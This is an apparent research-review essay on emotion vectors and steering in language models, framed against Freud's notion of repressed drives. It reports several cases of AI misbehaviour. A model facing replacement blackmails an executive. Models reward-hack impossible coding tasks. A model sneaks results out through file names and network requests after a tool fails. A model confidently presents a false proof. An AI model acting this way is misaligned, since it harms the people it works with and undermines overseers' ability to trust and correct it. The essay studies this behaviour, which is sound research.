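Researchers can also add a vector to the model's activity while it works, or subtract it, which they call steering. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant. It learned that the company would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Fairly mild steering made a large difference to how often it blackmailed him:

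| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm", or away from "desperate" | 0% |

Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of the model for this test because the finished one too often recognised that it was being tested. They also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Its rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

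One of these tasks was to add up a list of numbers faster than an honest program could. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat every time, compared with 30% of the time without steering. It wrote a program that checked ten numbers, assumed the whole list was evenly spaced and used a shortcut formula. The model's working notes showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" made the model cheat just as often, but with capital letters and exclamations.

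The calm notes are the closest these experiments come to a disguised return, because an internal signal changed what the model did without showing in its words. But the researchers had put the signal there themselves, and notes about adding up numbers seldom contain emotional language anyway. A better test would apply the same amount of steering to the model before and after post-training. If both versions cheated equally often but only the earlier one wrote panicked notes, post-training would have removed the signal's effect on the model's words but not on its actions.

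### Does training teach a model to hide emotion?

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotion might leave the internal signals in place and teach the model to conceal them. This concealment might then spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They did not train a model to test this possibility.

Some of their results count against the idea that Sonnet 4.5 was already hiding its emotions. Post-training strengthened its internal signals for gloomy and brooding states and weakened those for playful and spiteful ones, and its answers changed in the same direction. When asked about being retired by Anthropic, the model said before post-training that it would accept the decision, but afterwards it called obsolescence "unsettling". If post-training had taught concealment, we would expect the internal signals for gloom to strengthen while the answers stayed cheerful.

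The researchers also looked directly for hidden emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character feels one thing and shows another, such as an employee who is desperate after missing a promotion but calmly tells a coworker that the winner will do well. The vectors derived from these dialogues became active when someone denied an emotion that the situation implied. The vector for unexpressed anger became active while the model wrote a polite blackmail email, although the ordinary anger signal stayed fairly low.

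If these vectors represented repressed anger, steering the model with them should probably have raised the rate of blackmail, but the rate hardly changed. Steering instead made characters deny their feelings, as in "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the vectors represent the act of deflecting an emotion, which any model that predicts fiction has to understand. The blackmail test is less decisive than it seems, because even the ordinary anger vector raised the rate only up to a point. With stronger steering, the model told the whole company about the affair instead.

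They also found no emotional state that stayed active throughout a conversation. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words. A lasting state might exist in a form their methods missed, but for now these measurements show nothing that could function as a drive in Freud's sense.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) came closer to testing the warning. They gave models puzzles, some of them impossible, and kept telling them their answers were wrong. After eight rounds, Google's Gemma 3 showed strong frustration in over 70% of conversations, with replies such as "I give up" and long strings of sad faces. Models from other developers did so less than 1% of the time. The researchers then used 280 pairs of answers to train Gemma to prefer calm replies over frustrated ones. Across all their tests, highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%.

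If the training had only blocked the expression of frustration, another negative emotion might have taken its place. The researchers had a second model try to provoke Gemma in open conversation and scored the results for anger, fear and depression as well as frustration. Gemma's scores fell to about the level of other developers' models. Its internal signs of emotion also fell, even while it was processing very frustrated text. Training only the layers closest to the output did not work well, which suggests that the successful training changed more than the model's final wording.

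The trained Gemma still had trouble recovering from distress. When the researchers started its reply with extremely distressed text, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated. This could be a sign of buried distress, but the original model, before any post-training, did about the same. The training pairs showed Gemma how to stay calm, but not how to calm down once distressed. If that is the reason, practice at recovering should help, as it did when He and colleagues trained models to stop cheating they had already begun. If the distress were still present but suppressed, such practice should make it appear somewhere else.

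Soligo and colleagues tested this remedy on only one model, and they think a more capable model might be better at hiding emotion. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can also lead it to hide its intentions.

### The broken tool

Anthropic used emotion vectors again in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, someone asked the model a simple question, but the tool it needed for running commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times. It also tried to get its results out through file names and network requests. The "frustrated" signal peaked early, after the first dozen or so commands had failed, while the "desperate" signal rose gradually and then fluctuated. The "sorry" signal rose towards the end, as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

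The signal may have climbed through hundreds of failures because pressure was building, as in Lorenz's tank, or because it tracked the model's prospects, which worsened as each failure left fewer options. The model also wrote comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate", and these may also have raised the signal, since the model then processed them as part of its input.

Those comments also show that the model did not disguise its desperation, although the psychiatrist who assessed it had predicted that it would suppress distress to keep performing. Anthropic reports no steering experiment on this episode, so nobody knows whether the signal caused the model to keep trying or only accompanied the attempts. Researchers could find out by repeating the task while keeping the signal low. Even if the model then gave up sooner, this would only show that the signal affects persistence.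 Freud's claim would be supported if a copy trained not to express desperation then behaved worse in some other way than an otherwise identical copy without that training.

In another case, the model tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" signal rose while the model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck", and fell when it settled for a trivial special case. The model went over this approach 56 times before confidently presenting a wrong proof. The signals for hope and satisfaction were rising at the time, which counts against the idea that the false confidence covered up despair. A model that has learned to finish with an answer could also behave this way. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could reward models for admitting that a problem has no solution. If the model has only learned to finish with an answer, the false proofs should become rare and no new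 fault should replace them.

Anthropic also describes something like a slip of the tongue, which it calls answer thrashing. In roughly one training transcript in 10,000, the model tries to write one word or number, writes a different one, notices the mistake and makes it again. Signals for stubbornness and outrage jump when the first wrong word appears and return to normal once the model recovers, so the emotion seems to be a reaction to the slip. Anthropic thinks memorised sequences may be the cause, since the same thing happens with variable names in code.
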